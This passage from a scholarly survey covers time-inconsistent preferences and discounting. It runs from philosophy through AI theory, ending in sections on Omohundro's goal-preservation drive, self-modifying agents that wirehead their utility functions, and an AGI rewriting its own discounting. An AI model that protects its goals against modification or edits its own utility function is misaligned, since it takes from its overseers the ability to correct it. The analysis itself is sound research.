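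In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem proves what Yudkowsky's argument needs. The well-known theorems derive expected utility maximisation from axioms, but they do not show that an agent that violates the axioms will choose something worse than it could have had.

An agent with incomplete preferences might prefer A to a slightly worse version, A−, but have no preference between either of them and B. It might then swap A for B and B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

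Thornley's objection also concerns preferences at one time, and his solution is harder to apply when preferences change. After Monday's trade, his rule would forbid the 30-and-30 agent from making Tuesday's trade, because 28 and 28 is worse than the 30 and 30 it turned down on Monday. But by Tuesday's weights, accepting is worth 42 (28 + 14) and refusing is worth 41 (12 + 29). In Thornley's example, an agent with incomplete preferences can follow the rule without choosing anything it likes less, since it has no preference between B and A−. The agent whose preferences have changed has to choose what it now likes less, which makes the rule a form of resolute choice.

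In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales examines a more practical version of the argument. In this version, advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility, because it will avoid exploitation and avoiding exploitation requires acting that way. Bales concludes that the argument fails, but thinks we can learn something about how to model such systems from the way it fails.

Expected utility theory restricts how an agent ranks its options at a given time. So even if the argument Bales criticizes had succeeded, we would need a further argument to show that the system keeps the same utility function from one day to the next. Ahmed's money pump might provide one, if the system is likely to meet traders who can exploit changes in its preferences. Callender's reassurance that such traders are rare may apply less well to a computer program than to a person, because someone with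 a copy of the program could test it with many offers to find out when, and at what prices, its preferences change.

An agent can also act as if it had a fixed utility function without having one. Selden and Wei study agents whose tastes change but whose spending matches that of an agent with unchanging tastes. Pollak had found a simple case in 1968, in which utility is the logarithm of consumption. Suppose the agent with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 has 33 units to spend over Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with no interest. It plans to spend 18, 9 and 6. On Tuesday it gives Wednesday half the weight of Tuesday, so it divides the remaining 15 into 10 and 5.

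A sophisticated agent would also spend 18, 10 and 5, because with logarithmic utility its best choice on Monday doesn't depend on how it will divide the rest. An agent with fixed weights of 1, 5/9 and 5/18 would do the same, and would have planned to from the start. Their spending would also match at other prices and levels of wealth, so an observer who saw only their spending couldn't tell which of them had changed its mind. A trader could find out by making offers outside the market. Selden and Wei note that carefully chosen trades can still exploit an agent whose preferences change in this way.

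## Philosophical arguments: must an agent agree with its earlier and later selves?

The argument that an agent is irrational if a trader can exploit its change of mind between Monday and Tuesday assumes that an agent's choices on different days must be consistent with each other. Some philosophers defend this assumption. Others think a past self's preferences have no more authority than a stranger's. Still others think the agent was already making a mistake on Monday, because how much it cared about a benefit depended on when the benefit would come.

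### An argument from arbitrariness and exploitation

Callender rejects exponential discounting as a standard of rationality, but first he builds the best case for it he can. Stationarity has little appeal of its own, so he looks for reasons to accept the two conditions that together imply it. He supports time consistency by appealing to the threat of exploitation, and time invariance by appealing to temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a benefit is not in itself a reason to care about it more or less.

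Several prominent philosophers have defended temporal neutrality. Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who sees a person's present and future situations at nearly the same distance. Henry Sidgwick held that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. John Rawls, who did not share Sidgwick's utilitarianism, agreed that "mere difference of location in time" is not a rational ground for caring more or less. None of them objected to giving later benefits less weight when they are less likely or when the person will enjoy them less.

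Greene's *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* illustrates time invariance with someone who can choose a small reward on 1 January or a larger one at the end of the month, and who faces the same choice again on 1 March. If only the date has changed, a person who chooses differently in March seems to treat the date itself as important. In Callender's argument, this is arbitrary. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, which, with Fishburn and Rubinstein's other axioms, implies exponential discounting.

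The agent that takes the 16 on Tuesday is time-invariant, so only the premise about exploitation counts against it. An agent that fixes hyperbolic weights on a starting date and keeps them never abandons a plan, so ruling it out requires the premise about arbitrariness.

### What temporal neutrality implies

Greene objects that Smith, Sidgwick and Rawls argued against any discounting, so they shouldn't be cited in support of discounting at a constant rate. Greene also asks why one person must keep to one discount rate if different people may rationally use different ones.

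The comparison with tax is fair. The inference from temporal neutrality to time invariance is valid, because an agent that never discounts is time-invariant. But anyone who fully accepts temporal neutrality must also condemn most of the agents that Callender's conclusion allows, such as one that discounts by half every day.

In a later paper, Callender (2023) derives exponential discounting from weaker forms of neutrality. He starts from John McTaggart's distinction between two ways of placing events in time. An event is past, present or future, which changes as time passes, and it is earlier or later than other events, which does not change. Tensed temporal neutrality is the view that whether an event is past, present or future shouldn't matter. If so, an agent that ranks 30 on Wednesday above 16 on Tuesday should keep this ranking when Tuesday becomes the present, which is time consistency.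 Tenseless temporal neutrality is the view that an event's calendar date shouldn't matter. If so, the ranking should stay the same when the payments and the present move forward together, which is time invariance.

Both conditions still allow the distance between two payments to matter, so an agent can satisfy them with any constant discount rate. The preprint of the paper, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, describes a stricter condition that removes this freedom. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer it if the blue car would arrive today and the red one in a hundred years. This leaves only a discount rate of zero. (The formula in the preprint compares two goods that arrive on the same date, and an exponential discounter would satisfy it, so the explanation in words has to carry the condition.)

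Callender claims only that the derivation makes the appeal of stationarity easier to see, and even this depends on a generous use of the word "neutrality". Suppose someone takes a payment of 16 today over one of 30 tomorrow because today is nearer. Most defenders of neutrality would call this a clear bias towards the present, but Callender's tensed neutrality permits it as long as the person would have ranked the two payments the same way yesterday. His two forms of neutrality are therefore nearly the same as time consistency and time invariance, and they give someone who doubts those conditions little new reason to accept them.

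### Whether anyone cares about time itself

Callender's main objection to the premise about arbitrariness concerns pure time preferences, which are preferences for one date over another solely because of the date. Everyone accepts some impure time preferences, which have a further reason behind them. Callender once owned an unreliable car and never filled its tank, because he didn't expect the car to last long enough to use the petrol. Similarly, a person who wants a carnation for a school dance cares about the date only because the dance is on that day.

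Callender doubts that we can separate pure time preferences from impure ones. Waiting always makes a person older and brings them nearer to death, and the laws of nature may tie the physical processes behind ageing to the direction of time. To find a pure time preference, we would have to imagine someone who doesn't age or doesn't know that life is finite, and it is unclear why that person's standards should apply to us. Callender agrees that moving everything in the world forward by a year, including birthdays, bodies and the present moment, shouldn't affect anyone's preferences, but only because it amounts to renaming the years.

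Greene replies that the case for neutrality doesn't depend on pure time preferences. Suppose you prefer one cookie now to two tomorrow, partly because tomorrow's cookies are less certain and partly just because now is sooner. If the second reason is bad, it is still bad when combined with a good one. Greene adapts a case from Lowry and Peterson, in which someone chooses a fish and chip shop because it is more likely to cause food poisoning. Even if the shop were also cheap, the risk of food poisoning would not be a sensible reason to go there.

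Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, adds that a preference can be arbitrary without containing any pure time preference. Someone who takes a donut today because waiting is unpleasant has a relevant reason, but may give it far too much weight. Smartt also distinguishes whether a norm is correct from whether we can detect violations of it. He draws a comparison with John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, and climbing to staying at home. Maurice can make his preferences transitive by treating "staying at home after turning down a climb", which he thinks cowardly, as a separate option. If people can always redescribe their options like this, nobody ever violates transitivity. Jamie Dreier answers that the redescription may be false, because there is a fact about what Maurice prefers.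 Smartt thinks there is likewise a fact about whether someone cares about the date, even if no experiment can reveal it.

Callender replies to Greene that reasons may not be so easy to separate. He gives the example of not wanting to go to a baseball game downtown because it is too far, when the distance matters only because of the traffic. He would go if the stadium were next door or if he could get there instantly, but it would be odd to conclude that he has a small pure bias against distant places. The same might be true of time. This is a good reason to doubt that we know why people prefer earlier rewards. It doesn't help the agent in the Tuesday example, which stipulates that the payments differ only in their delay, so delay is the agent's only reason for treating them differently.

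In *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, Miller, Norton and Latham side with Callender and add an argument. To deliberate, an agent needs records of the past, such as memories. Records exist only where disorder increases over time, and wherever that happens agents age. So no agent that deliberates can choose between two dates without also choosing between two ages, and norms for pure time preferences are useless to it. They also report that measured time preferences depend on the method used. When researchers asked people to rate their agreement with statements about eating a meal tomorrow or yesterday, most wanted their favourite meal in the future and their most disliked meal in the past. When people instead moved a slider between yesterday and tomorrow, most put both meals in the future. Moving the slider may have encouraged them to think they could still avoid the bad meal.

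The argument from ageing seems to prove less than Miller and colleagues want. It shows that a difference in date always brings other differences, but Greene had already allowed for that. A deliberating agent can still ask whether nearness in time is one of its reasons and try to ignore it.

Callender has since moved towards a different position, and in the preprint he endorses Katie Steele's suggestion that preferences for particular dates belong in the utility function. On this view, champagne on a birthday is a different good from champagne a week later. Once the utility function includes these preferences, time invariance becomes an assumption about the remaining discount weights, and the disagreement is about time consistency. The drawback is that almost any failure of time invariance can now count as a difference between goods, so the condition rules out very little.

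### A discount rate of zero

Greene thinks the only rational discount rate is zero, except perhaps for a very slight bias towards the near in an endless life. A person who takes one cookie now over two tomorrow, merely because now is sooner, gets less pleasure overall. Greene says this person prefers a life that is worse by their own standards, for an arbitrary reason, and asks what preference we could criticise if not this one.

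Economists usually avoid such criticism. Following David Hume, they fault preferences only for conflicting with one another. Greene suggests that they disliked discounting as much as Jevons had, but settled on exponential discounting because their method allowed them to object only to inconsistency. Callender agrees that an argument for a discount rate of zero must give up Hume's view. Greene concludes that someone who keeps Hume's view should permit every kind of discounting and someone who gives it up should permit none, so neither has a reason to permit only exponential discounting.

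The phrase "by one's own lights" is open to question. The cookie eater agrees that two cookies contain more pleasure than one, but we can call the life with two cookies better only if we add up pleasures without regard to their dates, which a discounter doesn't do. So the argument must assume that a life's value is the undiscounted sum of what happens in it, or at least doesn't depend on the date from which we judge it. Many people find this assumption plausible, but it is very close to temporal neutrality itself.

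An agent with a zero discount rate is also time-consistent. It prefers the 30 to the 16 on both days because its standard doesn't depend on the day, so it doesn't need to consult Monday's preferences on Tuesday. Even someone who thinks that rationality makes no demands across time can therefore require time consistency in this example, provided that rationality forbids discounting at each moment.

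This guarantee covers only changes that come from discounting. Under any constant discount rate, an agent whose tastes change may still abandon its plans. Sidgwick had an answer for pleasures. What counts is how Wednesday's experience will feel on Wednesday, so an agent that revises the forecast it made on Monday is only responding to new information. This answer is harder to extend to ambitions and values, because a person may disagree at fifty with what they thought was worth doing at twenty.

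### Changing tastes and the authority of the past

Callender's second objection starts from such changes. We would find it strange if someone said they bought a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago. People learn, forget, and acquire new tastes and values. To remain time-consistent through all of this, an agent would have to predict every change correctly or never change. Earlier preferences should sometimes take priority, as when a person knows they will be drunk tonight, but someone who has grown wiser shouldn't be bound by last year's preferences.

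A person who changes course after learning something may only be following a conditional plan, which is time-consistent. Changes of taste and value are harder to plan for, since the person making the plan may not approve of them. But the agent that takes the 16 has neither learned anything nor acquired a new taste. Callender accepts that exponential discounting is the right policy in simple cases, such as setting an alarm for the next morning, because the sleeper will be much the same person and still want an income. He thinks such cases are rare, but the choice between 16 and 30 looks like one.

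He also points out that exponential discounters can regret what they did. Suppose an agent that discounts by half every day can have a wild Saturday worth 30, at a cost of 100 on Monday. On Saturday the cost counts for only 25, so it goes ahead. To keep the same ranking on Monday, it would have to value Saturday's pleasure at four times what it was worth at the time, or 120. Most of us instead stop counting pleasures once they are over, so on Monday we would wish we had stayed at home. Most theorems avoid the problem by comparing only outcomes that are still to come. The regret usually comes too late to affect any choice, but it shows that an agent with a constant discount rate can still disagree with its earlier self.

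### A person as a succession of selves

In *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption* (1994), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a person's history as a succession of separate selves, whose preferences may conflict and whose decisions affect later selves. In one experiment he cited, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute, and on another occasion for a minute followed by thirty seconds in which the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain. The self that remembers the pain seems to judge it differently from the self that feels it, and Kahneman asked which should decide about the future.

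Brian Hedden turned a similar picture into a theory of rationality in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). On his view, what is rational for someone now depends only on their present states of mind, and their beliefs about what they think at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about what other people think. Sarah Moss defends a closely related view in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy* (2015). She holds that a person is rational over time only in a derivative sense, because each of their momentary stages is rational.

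One of Hedden's arguments uses a machine that destroys a person and builds two exact copies. Philosophers disagree about whether the person survives as both copies, one or neither. If rationality required us to match our own earlier attitudes, each copy would have to settle this question to work out what to believe or prefer, and Hedden thinks neither should have to. A second argument is that people often can't tell what they used to think. Two people who are now alike in every thought and feeling should be equally rational, even if one of them used to think differently and has forgotten.

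If Hedden and Moss are right, the agent that takes the 16 need not have made a mistake on either day. On Monday it wanted its Tuesday self to wait, much as it might have wanted a neighbour to wait. It may have had good reason then to lock the 16 away, but on Tuesday it had no duty to want what it had wanted on Monday. Its present preferences can still include a strong concern for its future self, as a parent's include a concern for a child.

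Callender uses Moss's earlier work to make a related point about time invariance. Someone may discount differently in March because they have changed their mind about how to discount, without thinking that March is special. The charge of arbitrariness then fails unless one can show that changing one's mind without new evidence is irrational.

### Plans that hold a life together

I depend on my later self to carry out my plans in a way that other people usually don't depend on me to carry out theirs. Michael Bratman built a theory of agency on this fact in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People can't work everything out at the moment of action, so they settle some questions in advance and base other decisions on the answers. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday can book a hotel and turn down a dinner. This works only if intentions are fairly stable, so a planner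 must tend not to reconsider them without a reason.

Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight for the Free French. If neither option is better and the two are not equally good, he may choose either. But suppose he stays, then leaves, then comes back, with no new reasons. Each choice seems permissible when he makes it, yet he does little for either his mother or France. According to a theory based only on his state of mind at each step, nothing is wrong, but Bratman thinks something is, because the young man is failing to govern his life over time.

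This is the best challenge to the analogy between a past self and another person, but it depends on whether there is a plan that other actions rely on, and two people can share such a plan while a single person may have none. Unlike two strangers, two people carrying a sofa upstairs have a common plan, and one who lets go halfway without a reason is open to criticism. Bratman compares a person's self-government over time with acting together with others. In the Tuesday example, if the agent only hoped on Monday that it would wait, it had no plan to break. Taking the 16 is harder to excuse if the agent had decided to wait and promised Wednesday's 30 to someone else.

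The stability Bratman asks for is also a stability of intentions, not preferences. He describes a pianist who plays every evening and knows that wine at dinner will spoil his playing. Each day he decides not to drink, but at dinner he would rather have the wine. Bratman thinks the pianist can rationally keep to his decision if he would be glad of it later and would regret giving in. The agent that waits for the 30 seems to pass a test like this, because on Wednesday it has the 30, and the 16 it gave up would already be in the past. Someone who has already won a prize for intending to drink a mild poison would fail it, because drinking the poison would bring only regret.

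Hedden could ask why the pianist's opinion at the end of the evening should outrank his opinion at dinner. Bratman's later answer, in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), appeals to the aim of governing one's own life over time, which people who plan usually have. This aim gives most people a reason to be resolute in some cases. But Bratman's answer doesn't imply that every rational agent has the aim, and an agent that achieves it can still have preferences that change at dinner time.

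### Ultimate preferences and pooled preferences

A defender of time consistency might allow ordinary tastes to change but require deeper preferences to stay the same. Hedden considers such a principle, which he calls Utility Conditionalization. Callender explains that it forbids changes in ultimate preferences, meaning preferences between completely specific possibilities. Callender used to like coffee ice cream best and now likes chocolate, but his ultimate preference may always have been to eat whichever flavour he would most enjoy at the time.

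The agent that takes the 16 can't use this defence, because it ranks the same completely specific histories differently on the two days. If each history also specified which day is the present, the agent's rule would stay constant but its ranking would still change. Callender worries about this kind of redescription because a determined theorist could always find a constant preference underlying any change. He concludes that nobody could test the principle, which makes it useless to economists.

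Hedden rejects the principle for a more basic reason. It makes the rationality of today's preferences depend on yesterday's, and his arguments about copying and forgetting were meant to rule out that kind of requirement. A person who woke up with different ultimate preferences and no memory of the old ones would violate the principle without being able to find out. Hedden also denies that the risk of exploitation justifies the principle, because at each moment an agent controls only what it does then. Someone could still hold that rationality requires everyone to have the same ultimate preferences. A rational agent would then never change them, but only because it met the same standard each day.

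Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020), allows that people's preferences may change and asks how they should choose when they know this has happened or will happen. One suggestion is to let higher-order preferences decide. On this view, someone who likes chocolate now but wants to become the sort of person who likes coffee should order coffee. Pettigrew objects that our simpler preferences often improve our higher-order ones, so the higher-order ones shouldn't always decide. His own proposal, the Aggregate Utility Solution, is that a person should maximise a weighted average of the utility functions of their past, present and future selves, treating those selves as something like a group.

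Suppose that only Monday's and Tuesday's selves count in the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. Monday's self values the 30 as much as 20 on Tuesday, and Tuesday's self values it as much as 15 on Tuesday. With equal weights, the average is 17.5, which is more than 16, so the agent plans on Monday to wait and does wait on Tuesday. Its choices are consistent despite its conflicting preferences because it uses the same average on both days.

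If each day's self gives itself 90% of the weight, the 30 is worth 19.5 on Monday and 15.5 on Tuesday, so the agent again plans to wait but then takes the 16. Pooling therefore makes choices time-consistent only if the weights stay the same, as Millner and Heal found for groups. Pettigrew leaves people much freedom to choose the weights, and Callender thinks his proposal is incompatible with requiring time consistency.

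The result can also depend on how we compare the two selves' utilities. If Tuesday's self gets 75% of the weight and we convert Monday's values to Tuesday's units, the reward of 30 averages 16.25 and the reward of 16 averages 16, so the agent waits. The original values of the 16 and the 30 were 8 and 10 on Monday, and 16 and 15 on Tuesday. If we average those with the same weights, the 16 averages 14 and the 30 averages 13.75, so the agent takes the 16. The two days' preferences don't determine which scale is right. Economists face the same difficulty when they compare the utilities of different people.

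### Discounting for a weakening identity

If later selves are partly like other people, a person might reasonably care less about the more distant ones. Derek Parfit gave this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought our special concern for our own future comes from psychological connectedness, the number of memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits that link us now to ourselves then. A person shares more of these with who they will be tomorrow than with who they will be in forty years, so Parfit concluded that they can rationally care less about the later self. He was defending a discount rate based on weakening connections, not on time itself, so the argument is compatible with temporal neutrality.

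Ahmed objects that this kind of discounting makes an agent exploitable. His example is Alice, whose connections are half memories and half character traits. On an average day she loses 50% of the memories and 20% of the traits she started with. He chose unrealistic rates to make the effect visible. If she values future well-being in proportion to the connections that remain, her weights are as follows.

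| Days ahead | Memories left | Traits left | Weight | Weight divided by the previous day's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 0.445 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51.2% | 0.319 | 0.72 |

The ratio rises because the memories are lost before the more durable traits. Ahmed compares this to a lump of polonium, which decays quickly, and uranium, which decays slowly. Each day, the lump loses a smaller proportion of its remaining original atoms.

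By Tuesday Alice has new memories, so her connections to Wednesday are again half memories and half traits, and her discounting restarts from the first row of the table. If she can have 16 on Tuesday or 24 on Wednesday, on Monday she values them at 10.4 and about 10.7, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday she values them at 16 and 15.6, so she takes the 16. A trader can therefore use Ahmed's pump on her. The pump wouldn't work if all her connections decayed at the same rate, because her discounting would then be exponential. But a theory that works only for people whose memories and traits fade equally fast is of little use.

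Parfit thought that continuity matters too. Two selves are continuous if a chain of strong day-to-day connections joins them, even if few direct connections remain. Ahmed replies that giving continuity a fixed weight is like adding to the lump a third substance that never decays, and the ratio still rises. Alice could instead discount by the chance that continuity will break. Under plausible assumptions, this chance grows in a way that makes her discounting exponential. But it gives her no reason to discount a future in which she is sure to survive, which is the kind of discounting Parfit set out to justify.

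Alice could also give up time invariance and grow more patient with age, by just enough to keep to her plans. Ahmed finds this unsatisfactory because her connections to the next ten days may be just as strong this year as last, in which case Parfit's view gives her no reason to care more about them. Ahmed also considers the objection that nobody knows how fast their memories and traits decay. He replies that Parfit was describing how people ought to care about the future, and that this standard should also hold for someone who does know. Alice needs to know only that some connections last longer than others.

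Ahmed's mathematics seems sound, but his conclusion depends on treating exploitability as a sign of irrationality. Parfit's followers can resist that because they already believe that Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday are less than fully united, so they can treat the loss as a failure of cooperation between the two. Ahmed says that Alice is cheating herself out of her own well-being, but on Parfit's view the self she cheats is to some degree someone else. The loss is no smaller on this view, and Alice still has a good reason to bind herself on Monday if she can.

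## Formal arguments about AI: would an agent with time-inconsistent preferences rewrite its utility function?

A person who expects to change their mind on Tuesday has to limit what they can do then, for example by locking the 16 away. A program that can edit its own code can instead change the preferences it will have on Tuesday. AI theorists usually predict that a rational program would guard its preferences against change, but the same reasoning implies that a program that discounts by 1/(1+t) would rewrite them.

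### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives*, presented at a conference in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that a system will have unless its designers counteract it.

New goals would affect everything an agent did afterwards, and the agent has to judge those effects by the goals it has when it decides. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), an edited transcript, gives the example of an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who suggests that it should want to burn them. If the agent adopted this goal, it would destroy the books it now loves, so it has a strong reason to refuse.

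Omohundro also expected AI systems to make themselves rational. Competitors exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a system that can inspect its own code would look for all its weaknesses and remove each one if doing so took few enough resources. The agent that makes both trades in Ahmed's pump has such a weakness, and can't remove it without changing how it values the future. Omohundro's two predictions therefore seem to conflict for this agent.

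Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored somewhere. An agent might have a utility function that refers to its own stored copy, such as one that rewards the agent while the copy reads zero. An agent might delete part of a very large utility function to save space, if it expected never to use that part. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for costly revenge and show this to its opponents to deter them from attacking. He credits this last case to Carl Shulman.

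*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later page on his Self-Aware Systems website, adds cases in which the agent is under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a company's products, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In each of these exceptions, the agent changes its utility function because the change leads to a better future by its present standard, which is the same test the main argument uses.

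### Three ways to value one's own modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They assume it can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real system could do, but if an agent with this much freedom doesn't change its goals, neither will one with less.

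The three agents differ in how they evaluate a plan that includes a modification.

| Agent | Judges later events by | Expects its later actions to follow | Attitude to changing its utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy | seeks a function that rates everything highly |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent |
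| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | avoids changes that lead to worse actions |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess through a text interface. The program finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Making the replacement is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Its total value is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, regardless of whether it wins any more games. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10.

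The ignorant agent still wants to win, but it doesn't realise that the replacement would affect its later moves. It values two plans equally if they differ only in a modification, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that the replacement would make it stop trying to win, so it leaves its utility function alone.

Under the theorem about realistic agents, if the agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by that function in any situation the agent actually reaches. The agent may still rewrite its code in harmless ways, for example to run faster. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is nearly a tautology that a realistic agent does well by its first utility function, since that is what it maximises. They prove that this holds for every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard (2011),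 in *Model-based Utility Functions*, showed only that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications.

Two of the theorem's assumptions limit what we can learn from it about time-inconsistent agents. The first is that the agent's beliefs about its environment don't depend on how it has modified itself. This rules out an opponent who inspects the agent's utility function, and so excludes Omohundro's case of revenge. The second is that the agent discounts exponentially with a fixed γ. It can change the utility it assigns at each step, but not γ. Such an agent keeps both the same discounting rule and the same ranking of outcomes over time, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two a realistic agent would protect if it could keep only one.

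The three ways of valuing a modification can still be applied to the agent that weights by 1/(1+t). Suppose that on Monday it can either leave its code alone or make its Tuesday self use Monday's weights. A realistic agent predicts that without the change it will take the 16, which is worth 8 by Monday's weights, and that with the change it will wait for the 30, which is worth 10, so it makes the change. An ignorant agent expects to carry out Monday's plan either way, so it values both options at 10 and is indifferent between them. A hedonistic agent would prefer a function that gives everything the maximum value over either set of weights. The realistic agent therefore rewrites its discounting here for the same reason that it refuses to change its goals in the chess example.

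### How an AI might come to have such preferences

Miller and Yampolskiy treat the way an agent discounts as another preference that the economists' definition of rationality does not restrict. An AGI that made itself rational in this sense would have to remove any circular preferences, but it could keep discounting by 1/(1+t).

They describe three ways an AGI might get its utility function: it might emerge unpredictably from the AGI's code, it might come from human brains, or programmers might choose it deliberately. In the first case, they write, the preferences would "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are.

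This is true of sliding discounting, which applies the same formula again from the start at every step. Suppose an agent gives today a weight of 1, and we pick its weights for tomorrow and the day after at random from 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. Only nine of the 9,801 possible combinations make the agent time-consistent, because the weight for the day after must be the square of tomorrow's, as with 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.25 for the day after.

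But if the agent attaches its three weights to particular dates and keeps them, all 9,801 combinations are time-consistent, as the characterisation theorem implies. The claim about "most" utility functions therefore depends on what we assume is drawn at random. Many of the goals in this literature aren't defined relative to the present. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in the year 3000 ranks complete histories of the world, and its ranking doesn't change just because a day passes. Such a goal could also emerge unpredictably. Miller and Yampolskiy would need evidence that emergent goals tend to be defined relative to "now", and they don't provide any. Even if emergent goals were sliding, many of them might be close enough to exponential that the agent would lose little from the inconsistency.

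Human preferences give a better reason to expect time-inconsistent preferences in AI. If many people weigh future outcomes by how far away they are from the present moment, a system that copies their preferences may copy this too. Combining several people's preferences can also produce inconsistency even when each person is consistent, as happened with the group that averaged its members' valuations afresh every day. Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose a utility function to pick a time-consistent one, which would make an AGI somewhat easier to align with human wishes.

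### Working the rewrite

Miller and Yampolskiy start from Omohundro's case of revenge, in which an agent may gain by changing its utility function if this improves how other agents behave. An agent with time-inconsistent preferences can't rely on its later selves to carry out its plans, so in this respect they are like other agents. The agent therefore has a reason to change their preferences.

Their example is an AGI that consumes resources rₜ in period t and maximises the sum of

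U(rₜ) / (1+t)

over all periods, where t counts from the present. They propose that it replace this with the sum of

U(rₜ) / (1+t+m)

where m is the number of periods since the replacement.

To check the proposal, take any reward that arrives s days after the change. When m days have passed, the remaining delay is s − m, so the weight on the reward is

1 / (1 + (s − m) + m) = 1/(1+s)

The m cancels, so each date keeps the weight it had on the day of the change, and the ranking of dated rewards stays the same. On Tuesday, an agent that made the change on Monday therefore waits.

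But the rule for valuing a given delay changes every day. The next table gives the smallest payment tomorrow that the agent would accept instead of 16 today.

| Days since the change | Old rule, 1/(1+t) | New rule, 1/(1+t+m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 24 |
| 9 | 32 | 17.60 |
| 99 | 32 | 16.16 |

The new rule makes the agent steadily more patient. Before the change, it would have demanded double the reward to wait a day, but after 99 days it will wait a day for an extra 1%. Its ranking of dated rewards stays the same throughout, although an observer who compared only how it treats a one-day delay would conclude that its preferences had changed a great deal.

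The claim that a rational AI will preserve its utility function is therefore ambiguous when the AI discounts hyperbolically. Omohundro's test is whether the change leads to a better future by the agent's present standard. By the agent's standard on Monday, waiting on Tuesday is better, so it should change its utility function, understood as a fixed rule, to preserve its utility function, understood as a fixed ranking. The same change stops Ahmed's pump from working, so Omohundro's two predictions no longer conflict.

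The revenge case is only loosely analogous to a hyperbolic agent rewriting its utility function. An agent that acquires a taste for revenge changes its ranking to influence an opponent who can see the change, whereas the hyperbolic agent keeps its ranking and its later self doesn't need to see or be persuaded by anything. The rewrite therefore looks more like an ordinary case of goal preservation than an exception to it.

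The agent needs to rewrite its utility function only once. On Tuesday, it will prefer waiting to taking the 16 under the new rule, so it would count a return to the old rule as a loss. But if the agent first gains access to its code on Tuesday, it will fix Tuesday's weights and take the 16. The argument implies that an agent will preserve whatever ranking it has when it becomes able to do so, but gives no reason to think that Monday's ranking is better than Tuesday's.

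The agent also has to foresee that its preferences will change. A naive agent expects to wait on Tuesday anyway, so it has no reason to edit its code. An agent that uses 1/(1+t) only because it faces a constant risk of unknown size has no reason to either, since learning from its own survival will lead it to the same ranking as the rewrite would.

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the agent couldn't accept its later self's different choices, because then the function that weighs the periods against each other would not be its utility function. This is right for an agent that cares only about what it consumes and when. But parents sometimes let a grown child make a choice they think is worse, even though they don't come to share the child's preferences. An agent could similarly care about leaving its later selves free to choose. Miller and Yampolskiy might reply that such an agent has no conflict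 with its later selves, but it could still wish on Monday that its Tuesday self would freely decide to wait. Whether a rational agent has to protect its present goals is a separate question.

### What freezing a ranking can cost

The rewrite can have much larger effects on an agent with several kinds of reward. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, describes a person with a long-term reward L and a short-term reward S, such as food or drugs. At each turn the person maximises the sum of

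aⁿLₙ + bⁿSₙ

over every future turn n, where b is smaller than a. Each reward has a constant discount factor, but the person restarts the count at every turn, so they make sensible long-term plans and abandon them when a pleasure is close.

Armstrong asks how to make this person consistent. The obvious method is to freeze the weights as they are today, which is what Miller and Yampolskiy's rewrite does. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, a pleasure ten turns from now has about 0.3% of the weight of an equally large long-term reward. The frozen agent will still use these weights when that turn comes, so it will have lost almost all interest in one of the two things it used to enjoy.

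Giving both rewards the same discount factor has the opposite fault. With a factor of 0.9 for each, the weight on a pleasure ten turns away rises from about 0.001 to 0.35, and the agent starts planning long-term around its indulgences. Armstrong also suggests looking at how the person typically lives and designing a consistent reward that would produce roughly the same mix of pleasures and achievements with less waste. He thinks this would suit people who see their indulgences as part of who they are, while those who see them as sins may prefer the frozen version.

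In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that freezing seems correct by definition. If someone designs a successor now, the best design by their present utility function is one that follows that same function. This argument predicts well what the person would choose at that moment if they cared only about the discounted rewards, but it gives an outsider no way to decide which moment's weights to freeze. Someone asked in front of a dessert would lock in a different future from someone asked the night before. Armstrong's method avoids this problem by using evidence from the person's whole life, but it requires judging which parts of that life are worth keeping.

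### Six reasons the change might not happen

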